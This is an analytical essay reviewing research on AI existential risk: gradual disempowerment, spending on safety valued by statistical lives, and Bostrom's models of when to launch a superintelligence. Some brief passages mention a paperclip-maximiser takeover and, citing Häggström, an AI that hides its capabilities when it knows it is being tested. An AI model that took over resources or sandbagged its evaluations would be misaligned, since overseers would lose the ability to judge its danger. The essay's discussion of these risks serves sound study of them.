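MacAskill and Assadi want people who care about the long term to work on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Some of their proposals would delay irreversible choices:

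- international agreements on AI regulation or limits on computing power, to allow more time for deliberation
- clauses that make major treaties lapse unless countries renew them, especially treaties on space resources and the rights of digital beings
- a temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space

Others would improve the choices that do become permanent. Governments could make sure that no single country or company dominates the institutions that control advanced AI, and encourage wide moral debate before they settle anything for good.

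The proposals for delay seem more practical. Rival governments can agree that they want to survive even if they disagree about what a good civilisation looks like. They could also agree to postpone dividing up space, since each might fear getting a bad share. They would find it much harder to agree on which values to entrench.

### Do bad lock-ins already count?

A defender of maxipok can reply that most of this is already existential risk reduction. MacAskill and Assadi themselves count a global totalitarian regime that never ends as an existential catastrophe. If most lock-ins that steer humanity away from the best futures would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could have had, preventing them would increase the chance of an OK outcome, as maxipok recommends. Besides, a rule of thumb can be useful even if it sometimes fails. The world government example shows that maxipok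 can go wrong, but gives little evidence of how often.

This reply works for severe lock-ins, where the dispute is largely about words. It does not help with a permanent loss of 5% or 40% of humanity's potential, which is too small to count as an existential catastrophe but could still outweigh a small risk of extinction. It also makes maxipok harder to apply. Extinction is easy to recognize, but people can't tell whether a comfortable, stable society has lost nine tenths of its potential without knowing what the best futures are like.

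### A single disaster or many smaller ones

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause a permanent loss. One, decisive risk, is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. In the standard example, a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips takes over computers, factories and power supplies, and each gain makes it harder to stop.

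An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until a trigger causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh imagines a 2040 in which faked media have made public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and constant surveillance has destroyed trust in government. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. A healthier society might have coped with the blackout, but in this one markets crash, governments are too busy with unrest at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

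If this is right, work on manipulation, surveillance and job losses also reduces existential risk. The weak point is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations fell without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it does not explain why the survivors would never rebuild.

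### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power slowly, without a collapse. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour to function. AI could end that need even if every AI system did what its users asked.

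The process could begin in the economy. In the US, wages have made up about 60% of output for over a century and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so people both produce most goods and decide, through their spending, what to produce. Once AI does nearly all mental work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human decisions lose business to competitors that let AI decide. People who expect automation also stop investing in their skills, which speeds up automation. As wages fall, people have less to spend and their strikes become less effective. A growing share of production goes to supplying AI-run businesses and building the computers they need.

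If AI replaces human workers, governments have less reason to look after their citizens. States that live on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive because they do not rely on taxing their people, and taxes on AI profits could have the same effect everywhere. Human soldiers and police can refuse orders or let a hated government fall, but AI replacements might do neither. Elections might continue while AI systems write and interpret laws too complicated for voters or politicians to follow.

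Culture also loses a safeguard, because an ideology that ruins its followers has tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. Kulveit and colleagues point to "Sydney", a volatile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, which became part of later training data, and other companies' models could then adopt the persona after a few lines of prompting. The persona did little harm, but the case shows that a pattern can spread because machines reproduce it easily.

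Even a healthy state might not be able to correct a bad economy. Suppose the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. Nobody is poor, but everyone now depends on a state that no longer depends on them. Meanwhile, the companies can use their wealth to lobby for lower taxes and looser rules.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two end points. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little influence over where society goes. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities, and humanity could eventually die out. Even in relative disempowerment, humanity might lose most of its potential.

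Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that slows the decline. New technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites who broke power looms in 1811–1812 to the writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Countries also differ, so Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to take separate paths rather than share a single global loss of control.

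This makes a smooth, unopposed decline unlikely. It is weaker evidence that resistance would succeed, since, as Jedlička concedes, the Luddites' direct impact was short-lived. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers, so opposition is most likely to succeed early on. Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that hold back to be at a competitive disadvantage. The main question is whether a country can keep people in charge without falling so far behind that its rivals can dictate to it.

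Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support human participation. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### A stable autocracy in which nobody dies

Suppose a country's leader uses obedient AI systems to take control of every other government without killing anyone. AI then runs the police and the army, and enforces a constitution that keeps the leader's chosen successors in power. People are healthy and rich and can do most things, but they can't change the government.

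| Definition | Does the autocracy count? | Policy that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or global catastrophe | No, because nobody dies | None |
| Existential catastrophe | Only if it permanently forfeits most of humanity's potential | Prevent the seizure of power, if the loss is that large |
| Harmful lock-in | Yes, in proportion to the value lost | Limit concentration of power and keep decisions reversible |
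| Decisive risk | Yes, if the takeover is abrupt and the loss is drastic and permanent | Control advanced AI centrally |
| Accumulative risk | No, because society never collapses | Monitor smaller harms in case they weaken it |
| Gradual disempowerment | Partly: citizens lose their influence, but a human ruler keeps control | Keep the state dependent on its citizens |

Suppose such a regime has a 10% chance of arising and would preserve 60% of the future's value. Preventing it would save 4% of that value in expectation, as much as removing a 4% risk of extinction. Under maxipok this gain doesn't count, because the regime is an OK outcome. If the regime preserved only 5% of the value, it would be an existential catastrophe, and preventing it would be a priority under maxipok.

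Measures against AI takeover would not help here, because the AI systems obey their owner. Better control over AI could even make the coup easier, since the leader would not have to worry about soldiers refusing orders. The more useful measures would stop any one government or company from getting far ahead in AI, and keep people in the police and the army. Laws that expire unless legislators renew them would also help, but only while someone other than the leader can let them expire.

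These measures can conflict with protection against a sudden disaster. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring and strict rules for developing advanced AI. An agency strong enough to stop every dangerous project would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to rule the world. Governments could give it a short mandate and divide control among rival states, but one of them could then block the mandate's renewal while the danger remained.

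## The argument from people now alive

A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people now alive. For someone who gives no weight to the future lives it would prevent, and who finds discussion of dividing up resources in space too speculative, those deaths are most of the case for preventing it, and they may be enough. Governments already have a standard method for deciding how much to spend on saving lives, and several economists and philosophers have used it to calculate how large a safety budget would be justified.

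### Pricing a small risk

The method relies on the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. Suppose that 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies mostly infer such amounts from the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. Researchers can also ask people directly, or look at what they spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

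### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones applies this method to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), beginning with Covid-19. The pandemic had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP as people limited their economic activity to avoid infection. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount, so the comparison mainly shows that a rich country will give up this much when people are frightened.

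His model is more precise. The chance of extinction comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and until then people can spend a share $s$ of their income on reducing it. The best level of spending is the one at which another dollar of safety is worth the same as another dollar of consumption. That condition works out as

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \text{effectiveness} \times \text{risk} \times \text{value of life}$$

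Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is a multiple of yearly consumption: $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low figure for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, which gives

$$0.01 \times 1\% \times 180 = 1.8\%$$

of GDP. It is easy to see why this is the right balance for a single year. An American who spends 1.8% of consumption on safety pays about $1,000. Paying 1% more costs $10 and lowers the risk by one in a million, which is also worth $10 at $10 million a life.

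For his main results, Jones replaced the fixed effectiveness of spending with diminishing returns. In the baseline case, half of a 1% risk cannot be removed, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the best budget rises to 29.5% of GDP.

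Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different ones. The risk varied from 0 to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very low or money did too little to reduce it. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, the best budget also falls to zero if spending is a fifth as effective or if the risk is 0.1%.

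### Ten years of spending

The baseline budget cannot be the best one, because it costs more than twice what its benefit is worth. Giving up 15.8% of consumption for ten years costs an average American about $88,000. It reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

The problem seems to be a mismatch of time periods. In the March 2025 version of the paper, the equation counts the reduction in risk from ten years of spending but only one year's loss of consumption. If all ten years of lost consumption are counted, the best budget in the baseline case is zero. The averages from the simulations have the same problem. The rougher figure of 1.8% was correct for a single year, but spread over ten years it becomes 0.18% a year.

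This mistake only partly weakens the argument. Risk and the value of life enter the equation only as a product, so a risk ten times higher exactly offsets the mistake. With consistent units, a 10% risk justifies the 15.8% that Jones calculated for a 1% risk, and a 5% risk justifies 8.3%. Below about 2.4% the best budget is zero, so justifying any spending at a 1% risk requires an argument that the money would reduce the risk more effectively than Jones assumed. In the survey of AI researchers that he cites, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, so someone who shares the typical surveyed researcher's view should still want to spend a great deal.

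### A programme with a price list

Shulman and Thornley costed a list of measures for the US government. They started from the 1.85% chance per decade of a global catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion people out of a world population of under 9 billion, so an American's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1.03%. After allowing for people who will die of something else first, they got about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

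They expect the whole programme to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes protective equipment, prototype vaccines, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They then assume that it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit follows in three steps:

- A cut of 0.1 points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
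- At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, they are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and that share alone is worth $517 billion. Most of these inputs are conservative. Shulman and Thornley consider a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk more realistic. With that cut, a central estimate of the value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

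However, the 0.1-point figure is a judgement. The paper defends it by asking readers to imagine many possible worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claims that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. For pandemics, it has a second argument that doesn't rely on such guesses. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred roughly once a century. Lowering their yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes to draw on. AI safety and governance also make up only about $10 billion of the programme, so the paper is much stronger evidence for a large biosecurity budget than for a large AI one.

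### Does the longtermist argument overshoot?

Shulman and Thornley appeal to the interests of people now alive because they think the much bigger argument from future generations would demand more than voters would accept. If the loss of future generations would outweigh almost everything else, a government should make enormous sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk. It could pay researchers high salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or train people in sealed underground colonies to rebuild civilisation. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care, and voters would soon remove it from office.

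They also think that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much, because the best measures already pass that test and later ones add less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes control and a 10% chance that the resulting outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, but halving the other afterwards removes only a quarter of a point.

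A longtermist can accept the political point and still doubt that the difference between the two policies is small. It is small if the most useful safety work is cheap. But if making superintelligence safe took a tenth of GDP for a decade, a cost-benefit policy might fund much less than that, and the two policies would leave very different levels of risk. On Shulman and Thornley's view, longtermists can increase the budget only by persuading other citizens. If each American came to value the far future at $5 a year, that would justify spending another $1.65 billion a year on things like refuges.

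Arguments based on people now alive can also lead to spending figures that voters would not currently accept. No democracy would spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety for ten years without far more public alarm than there is now, and some economists have reached much higher figures.

### Would a planner build it at all?

Jones assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether a benevolent planner would allow it at all. In their model, consumption grows at 1.75% a year without AI that can do all valuable work and at 30% with it, but introducing that AI carries some chance that everyone dies at the start. The planner discounts the future at 3% a year and, on these assumptions, would accept the gamble only if the risk were below 0.28%.

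The result depends mostly on risk aversion, a number that describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5. Any value above 1 puts a ceiling on how good life can get, however rich people become. The tolerable risk is 45% at a value of 1, where there is no ceiling, and about 0.001% at 2.

They also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the risk, setting risk aversion at 1 to be cautious. If there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to remove both. For a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the figure is 87.5%.

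Their figures are so much higher than Jones's for several reasons:

- The payment removes the risk completely. Growiec and Prettner do not model how much safety money can buy, so their 10% is the most that perfect protection would be worth rather than a recommended budget.
- Their planner looks ahead for ever. At a 3% discount rate, about 30% of the weight falls on years more than four decades away, when many of the people alive will not have been born yet. Jones's baseline counts only the remaining life of people alive today.
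- Extinction also destroys the gains from 30% growth, which Jones leaves out of his baseline.

The biggest difference is in the value of life. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption as a multiple of bare subsistence, and their tables fit a starting level of about 47,000 times subsistence. For an average American, that puts subsistence at little more than a dollar a year. So in the model, people today are already close to the maximum utility and have almost nothing to gain from growth. At a risk aversion of 1.5, a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with 4.5 in Jones's baseline. If subsistence were about $1,100 a year instead, the planner would accept a risk of nearly 9%.

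So the 0.28% should carry little weight as a limit on acceptable risk. The willingness to pay is sturdier, since the same change would roughly halve the lowest figure, from 12% of consumption to 5%. (The choice between delay and risk involves other considerations, such as the lives that AI might save, and has its own section below.)

### From small risks to the death of everyone

All these calculations extend the value of a statistical life beyond the evidence for it. The wage studies concern risks of around 1 in 10,000. A 1% risk is a hundred times larger, and willingness to pay cannot keep rising in proportion because people run out of money. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk may not have $100,000, more than a year's GDP per person, to avoid a 1% risk. Jones's model partly allows for this, since each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.

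The usual value may be too low for other reasons. A worker who takes a dangerous job expects family and friends to survive, whereas extinction would kill them too. Growiec and Prettner cite evolutionary research suggesting that people should be more averse to a risk that everyone shares than to an equal risk that falls on individuals separately. British and American officials have recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents, because dying of cancer is worse. Shulman and Thornley think the same applies to starving in a nuclear winter.

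These errors probably do not cancel out exactly, but they matter less than they seem to. Halving or doubling the value of life would not change the conclusion about Shulman and Thornley's programme if it really cut the risk by half a percentage point.

### Why so little gets spent

If prevention is worth much more to people now alive than it costs, we might expect them to have spent more on it. Andrew Leigh, the economist and politician whose lecture on extinction the Australian Treasury published, attributes the underspending to five forces. One of them, that future people cannot vote or pay for their own protection, is irrelevant to this argument, but the other four would remain even if nobody cared about future generations.

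Safety is a global public good, so each country can hope that others will pay for it. By Shulman and Thornley's method, a measure that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $646 billion to the United States. If it cost $1 trillion, it would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

Companies have a similar problem, because a more capable model earns its developer money, while much of the benefit of a safer one goes to rivals and the public. Leigh concludes that markets will produce too much capability and too little defence. People in the industry seem to agree. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that several of them said the race for AI supremacy might be impossible to reconcile with safety.

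The remaining forces act on governments. Officials can price fire insurance because about one house in 300 burns each year, but they have no comparable record for AI and may underestimate the danger. Prevention also wins few votes, because nothing happens when it works. Leigh points out that many rich countries lacked protective equipment and tests for Covid-19 in early 2020, despite warnings about new pathogens from several earlier outbreaks, including SARS and Ebola.

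Leigh's account explains why spending on safety work would be too low if that work is effective, but it cannot show that the work is effective. A sceptic could say that spending is low because nobody has found much worth funding.

### What the world spends now

The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the main donors, updated in 2026, lists about $550 million of grants for AI safety in 2025 and forecasts about $1.8 billion for 2026. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient Giving, a foundation that mostly distributes the wealth of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave $400 million of the 2025 total. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) uses a stricter definition of safety work and puts 2025 giving at $220 million.

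These totals leave out governments and the AI companies. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). One week at one company is a small sample, and the company partly decides what counts as safety work.

| Amount | Per year |
|---|---|
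| AI safety grants, 2025 | $0.55 billion |
| AI safety grants expected, 2026 | $1.8 billion |
| AI part of Shulman and Thornley's programme | about $1 billion |
| 0.18% of US GDP | about $50 billion |
| 1% of US GDP | about $280 billion |
| 15.8% of US GDP | about $4.4 trillion |

For comparison, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $496.7 billion on data centres and other capital in the first three quarters of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*. Donors expect to give more than the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI, but far less than even the corrected version of Jones's rough estimate.

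*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of Coefficient Giving expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, for all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since gone public, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

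That would make safety work depend on the share prices of the companies it is supposed to check. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted guessed the chance was 10% or more.

### What would more money buy?

Everything depends on how much risk a dollar removes, and nobody has measured it. The papers make very different guesses:

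| Assumption | Cost per American life saved |
|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley's programme cuts the risk by 0.5 points | $0.4 million |
| Doubling the 2026 grants for ten years, at Jones's effectiveness of 0.01 | $0.8 million |
| Shulman and Thornley's programme cuts the risk by 0.1 points | $2.2 million |
| The first dollars spent on Jones's baseline curve | $25 million |

At $10 million a life, the first three are well worth the money and the last is not. Two of the four come from the same paper by Jones. With his fixed effectiveness, the first few billion dollars are very productive, but on his curve they achieve almost nothing, because removing a quarter of a percentage point of risk takes a whole year's GDP.

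More detailed models do not solve this. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. In the model, moving it early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. These gains are large, but they follow from Gan's assumptions about how quickly research improves safety.

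Fixed effectiveness is more plausible for small budgets. A neglected field usually has some cheap, useful work left to do, and this one is young. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only about 400 people worldwide worked on AI alignment in 2022. That supports spending several times as much as now. It is weak evidence for spending 1% of GDP, about 150 times the grants expected in 2026, because the cheap opportunities would run out well before spending reached that level.

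Money can also arrive faster than people can use it. In PierreChuzeville's scenario, $6.84 billion is available for strict AI safety work in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion, and its capacity does not catch up with the funding until 2033. Those capacity figures are assumptions too, and they may be too low if computing power can replace some of the missing researchers. But a government that tried to spend $280 billion in a year would have to fund many people with no track record in the field, and some of their work would probably make AI more capable without making it safer.

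### Cheaper lives elsewhere

Even $400,000 is a hundred times the roughly $4,000 it costs to save a life with bednets. Someone who cares equally about everyone alive might therefore give to global health instead.

The comparison is fairer if it includes people outside the United States. A cut of 0.1 points saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation. At $400 billion, that is $80,000 per life, or $16,000 if the cut is 0.5 points. Bednets are still four to twenty times cheaper. Researchers can also count the lives bednets save in trials, whereas the programme would most likely prevent nothing.

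AI safety might be more cost-effective than the programme as a whole, since it accounts for so little of the cost. To be as cost-effective as bednets, $10 billion of AI safety work would have to save 2.5 million lives in expectation, which means cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points. That is possible if the risk is 5% and the early money is well spent. It is much less likely if the risk is 0.5%, because the work would have to remove a tenth of the risk.

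This comparison rarely matters to a government, which spends most of its safety budget on its own citizens and would otherwise put the money into roads or clean air. It is a serious objection for a donor who can give anywhere. Bednet programmes could not absorb hundreds of billions of dollars at $4,000 a life, but they could absorb one donor's million. To justify funding safety work instead, such a donor needs either unusually good evidence about a particular project or some concern for future people.

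## When to build: the trade between delay and risk

Spending money can lower the risk from AI, and so can waiting. But waiting also leaves people exposed to every other danger for longer, so two people who both put survival first can reach opposite conclusions about timing. One wants to wait for decades because AI might kill everybody, and the other wants to hurry because something else might.

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.8% of the world's population. If a superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about as many expected deaths among people now alive as a 0.8% chance of killing everyone. On a simple count of those lives, waiting another year makes sense only if it lowers the risk of AI killing everyone by about 0.8 percentage points or more.

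### Launching now or never

Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence makes the most detailed case for hurrying. He had argued in "Astronomical Waste" that safety should come far ahead of speed. The timing paper reaches a different answer because it counts only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations for later work.

He starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence immediately and never launching one. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

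$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

This holds for any risk below about 97%. More generally, let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ the quality of life before and after. Launching is then better than never launching if

$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

If life after superintelligence is twice as good, the threshold rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, because ageing is harder to stop than he expects, the threshold falls to 33%.

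The threshold also falls if people care less about the distant future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years in present terms, while the 40 years people can already expect are worth about 18. The threshold is then 44%. So the 97% figure requires both a cure for ageing and people who value distant years of life as much as near ones.

### How long to wait

Most people who want to delay the launch of advanced AI want the delay to end eventually. Bostrom therefore assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances. Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens.

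His assumptions lead to a simple rule. If the risk falls at a continuous rate $k$, the best moment to launch is when it reaches

$$p^* = \frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+k}$$

A risk that falls by 10% a year (from 20% to 18%, then to 16.2%) has a $k$ of about 0.105. With $m_0$ at 1/40 and $m_1$ at 1/1,400, the rule gives these waits:

| Risk falls each year by | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
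|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | none | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting longest makes sense when the risk is high and safety progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, waiting does little to reduce the risk, and if it is very fast, the risk soon falls enough to build.

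A 3% discount rate lengthens most of these waits. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice changes from an immediate launch to a wait of 29 years. Expecting a better life after the launch shortens the waits. People may also value their first extra century more than their tenth, which makes them more cautious, though less than one might think. When the model includes all three changes and a starting risk of 50% falls by 10% a year, the best wait is a little over eight years, which still leaves a 21% chance that the launch kills everyone.

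The model overstates the harm of short delays. A constant annual death rate of 1 in 40 gives the right life expectancy, but it implies about 200 million deaths a year. The true figure is 62 million, because most people alive today are decades away from the ages at which death becomes likely. Using the true death rate in the same rule lowers the launch threshold from 19% to about 6%, and the wait when the risk starts at 20% grows from eight months to around ten years. The more elaborate models start from the same death rate, so their launch dates are probably too early as well.

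People's interests also differ by age more than an average suggests. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a launch, and so gives up almost no safety by waiting another year. Someone with a 5% chance of dying each year, which is typical at around 80 in a rich country, should accept a 32% risk from a launch if that risk is falling by 10% a year. Bostrom recognises this conflict and thinks giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier date, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

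Slowing ageing by other means would make it less risky for everyone to wait for safer AI. In one of his examples, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry a lower risk of death than waiting ten years does today. Several readers complained that he gave too little weight to such alternatives, including preserving brains for later revival. He agreed that progress in either field would justify a later launch, but noted that hardly anyone signs up for preservation and that longevity medicine has moved slowly.

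### Speed first, then a pause

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly, then pausing before deploying it widely. He favors pausing at that stage because researchers can learn much more from the actual system than from its weaker predecessors. They can test it in confinement, look for faults and use its own abilities to help with this work.

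In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after the system exists, then at 25% for a year, 5% for five years and 2% after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 16 months, which cuts it to about 10%. If it starts at 80%, the best pause is a little over six years. He also considers a case in which developers could have the capability immediately instead of in five years. With a 20% starting risk, they should take it immediately and then pause for the same 16 months.

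This advice depends on the early burst of safety progress, and nobody has measured how large it would be. Companies already have every reason to hurry towards the capability, so that part is easy to follow. Pausing once they have it would be harder, because a rival may be close behind, and he puts the current leader's advantage at only a few months. A 16-month pause would then require an agreement with competitors, and a fast race beforehand would leave less time to negotiate one.

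Safety tests could make the pause more useful. In another version of the model, developers do not know how dangerous their system is, but they learn a little from each test. In one scenario, under the best policy, developers launch a system with a 1% starting risk after an average of 1.4 years and one with a 99% starting risk after nearly nine. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, doubts that developers can rely on such tests. A system that knows it is being tested may hide what it can do, so developers can trust the results only if they already know that it is not deceiving them. Researchers would also have trouble telling when a pause had reduced the risk enough to launch.

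Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories. Some countries might sign an international ban and cheat. Computing power could build up during the pause and make progress sudden afterwards. A temporary ban might also become permanent, or leave behind a powerful apparatus of control. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up part of its lead, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

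One reader replied that most of these describe pauses that fail, and that a successful one would also cover military work and stop progress in algorithms. That answers the objection to an ideal pause, but is less help to a government choosing among the pauses it could actually enforce. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* offers a more modest goal, "building the brakes", or creating the ability to slow down in case stronger evidence of danger appears. Inspectors, monitoring of large data centres and a draft agreement would be valuable even to someone who hopes never to use them.

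### Who may take the gamble

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of people who die. One reader pointed out that, in the model, a 97% chance that everybody dies is then no better or worse than the certain death of a random 97% of people, because the average lifespan is the same. Most people would find it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the 97% chance of extinction is worse, because killing 97% of people would leave survivors who could rebuild.

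He answered that the 97% figure shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that his later models include more of what matters. He added that sending people out to kill a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the lottery would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. The first answer is weakened by the later models, which contain the same equivalence at lower levels of risk. For instance, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under his basic timing model is when the risk reaches 32%. The moral distinction is real, but a company that knowingly launched a system with a 32% chance of killing everyone would be doing more than allowing technology to advance.

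The other main complaint is about permission. Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but have a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, and the driver has given them that choice. Häggström points out that leaders of AI companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

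The taxi example fits an ordinary product release better than it fits Bostrom's patient, who stands to gain centuries rather than five minutes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once put his "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction he would accept from continued AI development, at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. At 2% per release, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving 35 releases.

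In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to the timing paper, Häggström proposes the consent of a solid majority of the world's population as a reasonable minimum for going ahead. He does not think everyone needs a veto, because that would forbid almost any large project. He also doubts that people have the preferences the model assumes. He expects that an ordinary person, asked what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 would be worth a thousand-year life, would say well below 1% or dismiss the question as absurd.

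Bostrom's defence is that an analysis can inform a choice without settling who makes it, just as a surgeon's figures inform a patient. That is fair, but a patient can decline surgery, whereas nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that somebody else launches. Delay raises a similar problem on a smaller scale, since a dying person whom an early launch would have saved has not agreed to wait. One difference that matters for policy is that extinction is permanent, whereas voters can end a pause they come to regret, though too late for some people.

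### Adding future generations

Even a little concern for the future lengthens the delay. A reader who rebuilt Bostrom's basic model supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the delay grows from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy drops from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to about 6%.

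On a fully impersonal view, the deaths of people now alive barely affect the answer. What matters is that some other existential catastrophe might happen first. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this trade. If the chance of such a catastrophe is $h$ a year, and the risk from AI falls at the rate $k$, humanity has the best chance of survival if it launches when the AI risk reaches

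$$p^* = \frac{h}{h+k}$$

The table shows how long that takes from a starting risk of 20%.

| Other existential risk per year | Wait if AI risk falls by 10% a year | Wait if it falls by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 51 years | 300 years |
| 0.1% | 29 years | 79 years |
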